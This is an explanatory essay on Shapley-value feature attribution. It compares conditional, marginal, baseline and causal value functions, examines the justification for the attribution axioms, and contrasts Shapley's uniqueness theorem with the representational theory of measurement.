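Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a model that takes two features, x and y, and returns y², ignoring x. Almost all the data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the outputs are 1 and 4. The input to explain is (5, 5), which occurs with a tiny probability and has an output of 25. As that probability shrinks towards zero, the average output approaches 2.5.

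Three of the rules then give these tables and scores:

| Present features | Conditional | Average over baselines | Single baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| x only | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| y only | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Score of x** | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score of y** | 11.25 | 22.5 | 24 |

The important entry is "x only" in the conditional column. Knowing that x is 5 implies that y is 5, because the two values only occur together, so the expected output rises to 25. x adds 22.5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its score is the average, 11.25.

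This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, although it appears to, because the axiom applies to the table. x is a dummy feature of the network, but it changes an entry in the conditional table, so it isn't a dummy player in the game. x and y are interchangeable in that table, so the symmetry axiom requires them to have equal scores. Janzing and colleagues resolve the same paradox in the same way, and add that the network is what people care about.

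Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, which is less convincing. They add a second model that returns x, and compare the scores for the two models with the scores for their sum. Under the conditional rule, y gets 22.5 from the first model, 0 from the second, and 13.25 from the sum. But they list one feature for each separate model and two for the sum. If both features are listed throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features someone lists, including features that the model ignores.

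They found the same behaviour in a linear model they trained on real data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting procedure kept three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero. The conditional rule still gave those seven features nonzero scores, while the single-baseline rule gave them zero.

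Part of the trouble there was too little data. Few patients share an exact blood measurement, so conditioning on one value may leave only the patient in question. If all of a patient's values are unique, every feature gets the same score, and a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to make them unique. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as a match if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two settings gave different scores and they saw no principled way to choose. Better estimates of the conditional distribution would help with this problem but not with the unused features, since x got its 11.25 even with the distribution known exactly.

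*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* concludes in its preprint that such differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation. The abstract of the published version uses "inapplicable" instead. Both words are a little strong, because the theorem applies to each column of the table above, although it doesn't help in choosing one.

### Exact calculations that disagree

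The alternatives to the conditional rule also differ from one another. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four published methods on two models that recommend whether a moving company should hire an applicant. The models have two yes-or-no features, being male and being good at lifting. Of the applicants, 50 percent are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't. Model A recommends hiring any man, and model B recommends hiring only men who lift well. The methods are used to explain each model's recommendation for a man who lifts well.

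| Rule for absent features | A: male | A: lifting | B: male | B: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (SHAP as defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All from one random applicant (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each from a separate random applicant (QII) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Every value equally likely (IME) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All of these scores are exact Shapley values. An auditor who looked at the first row would conclude that model A gives sex and lifting ability equal weight, when it hires on sex alone. Model B treats its two features identically, but only the last rule gives them equal scores. The other rules score lifting higher because good lifters are rarer than men among the applicants, which would change if the company advertised somewhere else.

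### Sampling noise and changed definitions

Sampling error also changes scores in practice, and it is easy to confuse with a difference in definition. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP scores vary when nobody has deliberately changed anything. They used four public datasets (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes) and five kinds of model. For each test case, they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time filling in absent features from a new random sample of 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. They compared all ten pairs of runs.

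For one type of neural network, the set of top three features differed in 24 to 30 percent of comparisons on three of the datasets, and in 49 percent on the fourth, a credit-scoring dataset called Give Me Some Credit. The top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons on that dataset, but in only 4.4 and 5.9 percent on the smaller credit and diabetes datasets. The scores themselves changed very little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have nearly equal scores, so small changes are enough to reorder them.

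In their most striking case, the model gave an applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. One run attributed the prediction to the size of the loan, existing credits and the loan's duration. Another attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history. This applicant was unusual. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

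More computing reduces this kind of disagreement. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, disagreement fell from 49 percent to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, it nearly disappeared when each run used the whole training set. The runs were all estimates of the same quantity, called the estimand, and differed because of random error.

A popular shortcut is to summarise the training data by 100 cluster centres instead of using random rows. Repeated runs then agree closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features under this shortcut differed from those under the full training data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random rows. Someone who checked only whether the runs agreed would have preferred the shortcut. Hwang and colleagues explain that the cluster centres are a different reference population, so they define a different value function.

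They also retrained the models with new random seeds. On the two small datasets, this generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background did. But retraining produces a different function, so two conflicting sets of scores can both be accurate.

### True to the model or true to the data

The marginal and conditional camps disagree about a definition, so more computing won't settle the argument. Janzing and colleagues think the conditional rule is disqualified because it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. In their view, KernelSHAP's marginal "approximation" is the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve it by replacing it with the conditional one. The SHAP program for tree models has since switched to the marginal rule.

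The marginal rule has its own serious problem because it runs the model on inputs that can't exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If we keep the first two and draw the third at random, it will almost certainly not equal their product, as it always did in the training data. The model's output on that input is an extrapolation beyond its training data, yet it goes into the score. An adversary can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work from 2020 by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

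Defenders of the conditional rule argue that its scores on unused features could reveal when a lender has dropped a protected feature but relies on a close substitute. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on four features, leaving out body mass index. The conditional rule gave body mass index a substantial score because it correlates with the features the model uses. They concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also detect such substitutes. The score also can't establish that the model relies on a substitute in any troubling sense, because almost any feature that correlates with the predictions will get a score.

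Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what someone wants to learn about. They recommend the marginal rule, which is "true to the model", for learning about a particular model, and the conditional rule, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world. They support this with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each rule. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, in rank order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking, which was nearly guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression. For a model that is linear in the log-odds, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measures.

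Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding those 40 together with some noise. They then fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model hadn't used. But marginal scores did about as well when Chen and colleagues switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds instead of six hours. The result is useful to a biologist, but it gives little support to conditional scores as an account of the model, since they succeeded by crediting genes that the model didn't use.

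Choosing to be "true to the data" still leaves a choice about whether the score should reflect which feature causes the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) considers a model that returns βx₂ and ignores x₁, where the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁ and both features have mean zero. Suppose x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature. Setting the season changes the temperature, so the causal rule gives x₁ a score of ½αβx₁. If x₁ is instead the temperature and x₂ the season, setting x₁ doesn't change x₂, so x₁ gets zero. The marginal and conditional rules can't distinguish these cases, because the model and the data distribution are the same in both. The marginal rule gives x₁ zero each time, and the conditional rule gives it ½αβx₁.

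### Stating the question first

A good reply to this is that scores should differ when they answer different questions. A town can be 10 kilometres from one city and 30 from another, and both distances are real. Similarly, once someone states a question precisely enough to fix the value function, that function has exactly one set of Shapley values.

Merrick and Taly develop the reply for reference populations. They treat each attribution as the answer to a contrastive question about why an input got its output rather than the outputs that the reference inputs got. On this view, the different scores are compatible because they answer different questions. They also prove that the scores against a population are the average of the scores against its members. In the y² example, y scores 24 against the baseline (1, 1) and 21 against (1, 2), which average to the 22.5 in the table.

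Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* shows how stating the question can lead to a better explanation. In an invented dataset, a survival show rejects, wait-lists or auditions people according to muscle mass, height and sex. A man with middling muscle mass is wait-listed, but a woman with middling muscle mass is wait-listed only if she is tall enough. One rejected woman has middling muscle mass and is too short. With its default settings, SHAP compares her with everyone and ranks muscle mass first. Her agent wants to know why she wasn't wait-listed, so Pliatsika compares her only with wait-listed people and scores only that outcome. Muscle mass then contributes nothing, and sex becomes the main reason. Under the rules that generated the data, this is the right answer to the agent's question.

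Sundararajan and Najmi try to restore uniqueness with axioms about the network itself rather than about a table. They call the single-baseline method Baseline Shapley and state that it is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its score.

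As printed, the result needs repair. The list omits completeness, and without it a method that gives every feature zero would qualify. The proof also relies on the reduction to cost sharing that Lundstrom and colleagues refuted with their sign-reversing counterexample. But the reply doesn't depend on this result. A fixed baseline determines every entry in the table, and Shapley's original theorem then applies without any gap. (One still has to prefer Shapley's axioms for tables to those of Integrated Gradients, which uses the same baseline and gives different scores.)

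### What could justify the choice

So uniqueness returns once someone has fixed the value function, but the theorem can't justify choosing one value function over another. Any list of scores that adds up to the output minus the baseline output can be turned into a value function by defining v(S) as the sum of the listed scores for the features in S. Each feature then adds its own listed score to every group it joins, so the Shapley values of v are the original list. Every such list is therefore the unique Shapley answer for some value function. Whatever makes one list better than another has to come from the link between the value function and the network, and Shapley's axioms place no conditions on that link.

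One could add axioms that do. Requiring a score of zero for any feature the network ignores would exclude the conditional rule. But an average over baselines meets this requirement with any reference population, so all three of the marginal-type methods that disagreed about model B satisfy it. Chen and colleagues also reject the requirement for the gene search because it hinders the search.

Causal reasoning can settle whether the absent features should change when the present ones do. Pliatsika argues that it can't settle the other choices, because even someone who knew every causal relation in the data would still have to choose which people to compare the applicant with. She also doesn't think the field should standardise on one configuration, because that would fix the question being answered, and the applicant may be asking a different one.

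The choice of baseline also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the best baseline for a rejected borrower has the same age as the borrower, so that the scores cover only what the borrower can change. This is sensible for the borrower, but a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets a Baseline Shapley score of zero. If the lender were discriminating by age, the scores would not show it, so an auditor would need a baseline with a different age. Both sets of scores would satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

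## Are the axioms facts about networks or rules for sharing credit?

Once someone has fixed a value function, line 1 of the argument still needs a reason why a good measure of contribution must satisfy these axioms. One possible reason is that an axiom describes something true of networks, so a method that breaks it is wrong about the network. Another is that an axiom sets a standard for dividing a total. Housemates might agree to split the rent by room size, for example, and people could call that agreement fair or unfair, but inspecting the house would not show it to be false.

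Most of the axioms combine a factual condition, such as "the output never depends on this feature", with a rule about which score to give when it holds. We can check the condition in the function, but the rule needs a separate defence, and how good that defence is depends on the axiom and on what people want from the scores.

### Completeness and linearity

Completeness requires a method to account for the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a sanity check and consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium estimated from credit data. If a customer pays 90 dollars above the baseline, the insurer can then show them where all 90 dollars come from.

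The axioms are partly factual. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature alone produced the change in output, and completeness gives it a score equal to the change. Plain gradients fail this test. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so x gets no credit even though it produced the whole change.

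When several features differ, the network doesn't determine each one's share of the credit. The loan model adds 4 to the risk when short history and heavy credit use occur together, and nothing in the model assigns 2 to each. Completeness only requires that the full 4 be distributed among the features. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. They study how much features matter in a population rather than in one output, but their objection applies here too.

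Linearity is most convincing for models that are sums, such as Lundstrom and colleagues' example of an ensemble of voting models. Without some such axiom, scores can be useless even for a linear model. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that gives dummy features nothing and splits the total equally among the other features. It satisfies completeness, symmetry and dummy, yet a feature with a coefficient of 100 gets the same score as one with a coefficient of 0.01.

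But the axiom covers every way of writing a function as a sum, including sums that the network never computes. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". Additivity also stops being useful when the bank turns a number into a decision. If the bank averages two risk models and rejects anyone above a threshold, its decision isn't a weighted sum of the decisions the two models would have made separately.

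Kumar and colleagues' main example is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected output is zero, so every entry in the table is zero except the one for the full set. Each of the d features therefore gets a share of f(x)/d, whatever its value. With values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores 6.67, even though adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 20, adding 1 to the second raises it by 10, and adding 1 to the third raises it by 2.

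They present this as a problem with additivity, but completeness and symmetry alone force the equal split, because the features are interchangeable in the table. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives 6.67 to each feature, so the problem isn't limited to Shapley values. As with the earlier products, the equal split fits the fact that setting any feature to zero would make the whole output zero, but it doesn't show how small changes affect the output.

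A broader defence is that attribution is a deliberate linear summary, which is how Lundberg and Lee define an explanation. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that Shapley values are a least-squares fit, the scores whose sums come closest to the entries in the table under a particular set of weights. A straight line fitted to curved data can be a useful summary if nobody mistakes it for the curve. On this view, completeness and linearity are properties of the summary and need not be facts about the network.

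This is a fair defence of the calculation, but even the closest summary can be poor. For the product model, it predicts 6.67 for each feature alone and 13.33 for each pair, when the correct entries are all zero. It is right only for the empty set and the full set, where completeness requires it to be. The three scores don't show this error, because a model that simply added 6.67 for each feature would have the same scores and no error. Which summary is closest also depends on the weights, and Verdinelli and Wasserman call these non-intuitive.

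### Symmetry

Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that play the same role and have the same values. A method that scores them differently must be using something other than the function, such as the order of the columns, so symmetry is hard to object to as a ban on arbitrary treatment. Whether equal scores are useful depends on what people use them for.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) examines the popular practice of ranking features by Shapley value and keeping the top few. If two features are near copies, symmetry gives them nearly equal scores. The top few may then include both, although the second adds almost nothing to the first.

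In one of their examples, three passengers live along the same road, and a taxi earns 3 for driving to the first home, 7 to the second and 10 to the third. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. This is a sensible way to split the fare, since all three share the first stretch, two share the second and one pays for the last. But for the driver, the third passenger alone brings in 10, so the other two add nothing. They aren't dummies, because each would add something if the third passenger stayed at home.

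Fryer and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model that returns the largest of three features, whose averages are 5, 10 and 20. They value a set of features by how much it reduces squared error. The third feature alone reduces it by 546, as much as all three together, but its Shapley value is 325, and the first two features receive 70 and 151.

Choosing features by rank can also select the wrong ones. Suppose one feature is worthless alone but raises the value of either of two others from 7 to 10, while those two together are worth only 7. The first feature scores 2 and the others score 4 each. Keeping the top two gives a value of 7, but keeping the lowest-ranked feature with either of the others gives 10.

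A simulation by Fryer and colleagues shows how much the scores depend on the value function. They generated a million rows in which the outcome is the sum of three features plus noise. A fourth feature, Z, is the same sum with separate noise, so it adds no information once the other three are known. SHAP still ranked Z first, with an average score of 1.4 against 1.1 for each of the others. SAGE, a Shapley method that scores how much each feature improves the model's predictions, gave Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. Both methods use the Shapley value, so the axioms can't explain why one suits the task better. In a simulation like the example with scores of 2, 4 and 4, however, SAGE also ranked the most useful feature last. Fryer and colleagues warn that describing abstract axioms as "favourable and fair" invites "magical thinking".

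These examples don't count against the Shapley value as a way to divide a total. The taxi shares are a good way to split the fare, but they are a poor guide to which passenger the driver needs.

### Dummy

Dummy is the axiom closest to a plain fact. If the function never depends on a feature, the feature played no part in the output, and a method that credits it is wrong about the function. But the axiom covers little, because it applies only to features that make no difference at any input and doesn't guarantee a nonzero score to features that do make a difference.

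Verdinelli and Wasserman want a feature to have zero importance if and only if the expected outcome doesn't depend on it. They show that correlation between features interferes with this. Suppose only one of d features affects the outcome, but all d are perfect copies of one another. The Shapley value splits the importance equally among them, so when d is large, the one feature that matters looks unimportant. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can also have a large Shapley value if its copies do affect it.

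Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore add two more axioms. Importance shouldn't depend on how the features correlate, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. They construct measures that satisfy all three axioms, but call the result a "Faustian bargain" because removing the effect of correlation means estimating outcomes for combinations of features that hardly appear in the data. If the features are perfect copies, these combinations never appear, and they think nobody can then estimate the feature's importance. They recommend a simpler measure instead, based on how much predictions worsen without the feature, even though correlation can still distort it.

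*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) doesn't accept the axiom about correlation as a general rule. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of its price. Both should be discounted for the overlap if the goal is to learn what each contributes uniquely, but not if it is just to find useful predictors. The paper proposes a single "minimal axiom", that a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The Shapley value also breaks this axiom, because it can credit a feature just for correlating with a useful one.

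So statisticians who agree on the mathematics still choose different axioms for "importance", because they want to learn different things from the data.

For a single output there is a further problem, because a feature can matter elsewhere in the function and make no difference to the case at hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of tiny models that includes this one:

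| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, regardless of x₂. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets 1. The average output is 0. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 2, and revealing x₁ then lowers it to 1, so the two effects of x₁ cancel.

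This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because x₂ matters when x₁ is 0. A defender of SHAP can also say that x₂'s score is justified, since learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2 when x₁ is unknown. But a person who reads that x₁ contributed nothing would expect changing x₁ to make no difference, when in fact it moves the output from 1 to 3.

Huang and Marques-Silva had already published classifiers with this fault, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that it undermines the use of Shapley values in high-stakes decisions. Létoffé and colleagues construct the same fault in yes/no classifiers, in continuous functions with limited steepness, and in arbitrarily smooth functions. This addresses a possible objection that the early examples were artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. They also prove that, for any number of features from four up, some yes/no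 classifier gives the top score to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. These proofs show that such models exist but don't establish how often trained networks behave this way.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a repair that keeps the Shapley value and changes only the value function. A set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. In the table above, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Irrelevant features always score 0.

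They compared the new rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, scoring agreement from 0 to 1 with the most weight on the top features. For practical reasons, they checked each guarantee against a sample of inputs instead of all possible inputs. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on a census dataset and about zero on the digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. The comparison shows that the two methods disagree, but it shows that SHAP is wrong only if one already accepts guarantees as the right standard.

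That standard also has drawbacks. In the loan-denial example, guaranteeing the exact risk estimate requires all four factors, so each would score 1/4. The applicant couldn't tell from these scores that the delinquency added 3 and the recent inquiries 2.5. The new scores also add up to 1 rather than to the change in the output, and they are no longer linear across models. A model and its negative have the same guarantees and so the same scores, but their sum is always zero and has no relevant features. Shapley's axioms still hold for the new table, but they no longer provide some of the properties that made them attractive for explaining a network.

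### What happens when the axioms get stronger

One could try to repair such cases by strengthening the axioms instead. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that several natural ways of doing so lead to contradictions. The usual versions are compatible with one another, since Integrated Gradients satisfies them for well-behaved functions. The trouble starts with small changes:

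- Suppose completeness required the scores to add up to the output itself, with no baseline. A model that always returns 5 depends on no feature, so by the dummy axiom every score is zero, and zeros don't add up to 5.
- Suppose the dummy axiom also gave zero to any feature that makes no difference near the input. Take a model that returns 1 if x₁ is at least 0 and returns 0 otherwise, with a baseline well below zero and an input well above it. Near the input, nothing changes the output, so every score is zero, but completeness requires them to add up to 1.
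- Suppose symmetry applied whenever two features are interchangeable in the function, even if their values differ. Take a model that counts how many of two features are at least 0, with a baseline where both are negative and an input where only the first is positive. Completeness, dummy and linearity give scores of 1 and 0, but the stronger symmetry requires equal scores.

The second contradiction matters most for explaining single outputs. A rejected applicant may well want a score of zero for anything that makes no difference near their own record, and also scores that account for the whole gap between them and an approved applicant, but no method can always provide both.

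Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the standard axioms are already too restrictive. They prove that any method with completeness, linearity and dummy gives each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also satisfies a continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. For a sharply curved network the limit is loose enough to allow the disagreements between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

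Their alternative keeps only linearity and adds a different continuity condition: if a sequence of models converges, so do their scores. They start with models simple enough that they feel confident about the scores, which return 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Weighted sums of these box models can approximate any continuous model. Once someone has chosen scores for the box models, linearity and continuity determine the scores for the others.

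For two features that range from 0 to 1, they suggest box scores that lead to a familiar result. The score for x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its actual value and x₂ varies evenly over its range, and likewise for x₂. But if the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, then x₂ gets a score of 1/2, the average output, which breaks the dummy axiom. Subtracting the average output would fix this case, and the framework allows that. It allows a huge range of methods, because attribution becomes a choice of how to weight the space of inputs. This makes the choice more explicit than a list of axioms does, but someone still has to decide what scores to give each box, and the network doesn't determine that.

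### Implementation invariance

Unlike the other axioms, implementation invariance restricts what information a method may use. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that SHAP satisfies it but two older methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, don't. Both work backwards through a network's layers and replace gradients with differences between the input and the baseline, and their results can depend on how the layers are arranged.

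The axiom is still used. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that it holds for a method that follows causal relations among the features. The proof keeps those relations fixed and varies only the model.

There is a good case for implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that attribution ordinarily means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention implementation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues that scores that depend on implementation may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

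But if "how the model reasoned" refers to the network's internal steps, the axiom keeps the argument from reaching line 4. The attribution scores would be the same whichever steps the network took, as they were for the two credit models, one using a stored table and the other a step-by-step calculation.

Two small networks that return the larger of two numbers make this concrete. Both can be built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Network A computes the excess of x₁ over x₂, counts it as zero if it is negative, and adds it to x₂. Network B computes the average of the two numbers and adds half the gap between them:

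A: x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

B: (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2

Network B computes the gap as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), one of which is always zero. At the input (3, 1), network A adds the excess, which is 2, to x₂, which is 1. Network B adds half the gap, which is 1, to the average, which is 2, so both networks return 3.

On the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1), x₁ is larger than x₂ at every point after the baseline. The output therefore rises exactly as fast as x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives scores of 3 and 0. For the Shapley value, the output is 3 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone and 3 with both. x₁ adds 3 if it is included first and 2 if it is included second, which averages to 2.5. x₂ adds 1 if it is included first and 0 if it is included second, which averages to 0.5.

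| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at (3, 1) | 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Shapley value | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |

Both networks use x₂, although its Integrated Gradients score is 0. Network A starts with x₂, then adds an excess that subtracts it again. The score is correct in that x₂ makes no difference to the output along that line, but it is a poor description of either calculation. Someone who read the scores as a record of the steps might wrongly conclude that the network ignored x₂.

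For Shapley values with a fixed baseline or reference population, the argument requires only that two networks compute nearly the same function, which matters because separately trained networks rarely match exactly. If their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, each marginal contribution differs by at most 0.02, and so does each score. Integrated Gradients has no such guarantee, because two functions can have nearly the same values but quite different slopes. A difference in slopes is still a difference between the functions, though, and two networks with the same slopes can compute their outputs through different steps.

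Attribution scores can still rule out some accounts of how a network computes its output. If a method satisfies the dummy axiom, a nonzero score for x₂ excludes every process that never uses x₂. More generally, anything we learn about the function from the scores limits the processes that could have computed it. But the scores can't distinguish between the processes that remain, and neither could a complete list of the network's outputs for all possible inputs.

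Choosing a method that breaks the axiom doesn't help much either. Such a method can give different scores to networks with the same outputs, but the difference may come from the method's own rules and have little to do with the networks' steps. The method may also give the same scores to networks that take different steps. DeepLIFT's basic rule, for example, gives 3 and 0 for both network A and network B.

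Implementation invariance is desirable when the question is how a model's output depends on its inputs. Suppose a bank replaces network A with network B, a faster rewrite that gives the same risk estimate for every possible applicant record. The reasons in a rejection letter shouldn't change because of the rewrite, and an implementation-invariant method keeps them the same.

An engineer has to look inside a network to tell which of the two calculations it is running. Setting the excess in network A to zero lowers its output from 3 to 1, while setting the gap in network B to zero lowers its output only to 2.

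## Representation, scale and meaningfulness in measurement theory

According to line 3 of the argument from uniqueness, the scores of the only method that satisfies the axioms are the correct contributions. The word "correct" makes this a claim about measurement. The mathematical theory of measurement also has axioms and results called uniqueness theorems, but Shapley's theorem has different premises and a different conclusion, so it does not do for attribution scores what those results do for length.

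### Rods laid end to end

In the representational theory of measurement, measuring something means assigning numbers to objects so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the objects. Patrick Suppes and others developed the theory from the 1950s on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls it still the most influential mathematical theory of measurement.

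Its standard example is length. Suppose we have a pile of straight rods but no ruler. We can put two rods side by side and see which reaches further, and we can lay rods end to end to make a longer one. Neither activity involves a number. The axioms describe what we would observe:

- We can compare any two rods, and if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c.
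- The order in which we join rods makes no difference to how far they reach.
- If a is at least as long as b, it still is after we add the same rod to each.
- Adding a rod always makes the row longer, and enough copies of any short rod will outreach any long one.

These axioms are claims about rods, and some objects violate them. Soft dough rods, for example, might squash when we push them together. Even steel rods fit the axioms only approximately, because many differences too small to see can add up to a visible one.

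If the axioms hold, a representation theorem guarantees that we can assign each rod a positive number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their numbers. The proof is close to a procedure for finding these numbers. We choose one rod, u, as the unit and make many copies of it. We then lay ten copies of another rod, a, end to end beside a row of copies of u. If the ten reach past 27 copies of u but not past 28, then a's number is between 2.7 and 2.8. A hundred copies of a might narrow this to between 2.74 and 2.75. As we use more copies, the bounds converge on a single value, which is a's length in units of u.

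A second theorem establishes how much choice is left. Any other numbers that mirror the order and the joining must fit the same counts, so the ratio of a's number to u's must stay the same. We can choose only the number for u, and changing it, as when we switch from metres to yards, multiplies every length by the same amount. Measurement theorists call this result a uniqueness theorem, but "scale uniqueness theorem" is clearer here. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales*, say that the core of the representational theory is finding these two theorems.

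### Measuring by joint effects

Because sensations can't be laid end to end as rods can, the physicist Norman Campbell concluded that they could at best be put in order, which didn't justify adding them or taking their ratios. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed, in their theory of conjoint measurement, that order can be enough if two factors jointly produce an effect, as the temperature and pressure of a gas jointly produce its volume.

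Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, illustrates it with experiments on how well rats solve problems, depending on their hunger, the size of the food reward and their prior learning. Suppose an experimenter keeps prior learning fixed and ranks nine groups of rats from worst (1) to best (9), with these invented results:

| | Small reward | Medium reward | Large reward |
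|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly hungry | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Hungry | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Very hungry | 5 | 8 | 9 |

If performance depends on the sum of a hunger value and a reward value, the ranks must satisfy several cancellation axioms. Single cancellation requires that if hungrier rats do better with one reward, they do better with every reward, and that if rats do better with a larger reward at one level of hunger, they do so at every level. The ranks satisfy this axiom because they rise along every row and down every column.

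An additive model must satisfy double cancellation, a condition on trade-offs between hunger and reward. Hungry rats with a small reward (rank 3) beat slightly hungry rats with a medium one (rank 2), so the step up to "hungry" is worth more than the step up to a medium reward. Very hungry rats with a medium reward (rank 8) beat hungry rats with a large one (rank 7), so the step up to "very hungry" is worth more than the step up to a large reward. Both steps in hunger together must then be worth more than both steps in reward, so very hungry rats with a small reward should beat slightly hungry rats with a large one. But the very hungry rats rank 5 and the slightly hungry rats rank 6. No values for hunger and reward can add up to produce this order, so the data refute the additive model.

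If the data satisfy the axioms and some technical conditions that guarantee enough levels of each factor, suitable amounts exist. Only their zero points and shared unit can be chosen freely.

Experimenters test axioms in this way. Rizza describes studies in which people hear two sounds and produce a third whose loudness is the average of the two. The third sound is consistently louder when the first two come in one order than in the other, so a theory of this averaging can't include an axiom that order makes no difference. A different axiom about order, from Louis Narens's theory of how people assign numbers to stimuli, passed experimental tests in 2000 and 2003.

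### What attribution leaves out

Set beside length, Shapley's theorem has a different subject:

| | Length | Shapley value of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the axioms constrain | how rods compare and join | how a rule assigns scores |
| What people observe | which rod reaches further | the model's outputs for chosen inputs |
| What could refute the axioms | rods that behave differently | no network |
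| What "unique" means | the numbers are fixed apart from the unit | only one rule satisfies the axioms |

The rats in the example could have fitted an additive model but didn't. A network cannot fail in this way, because the Shapley value satisfies Shapley's axioms for every possible table of outputs. Checking that a set of scores adds up to the change in output tests the program that calculated them. *Success Without Measure* (Devereaux, 2026) describes a similar problem with methods that score historical texts for psychological traits. The operations that make it possible to score the texts also limit the evidence researchers can use to judge the scores.

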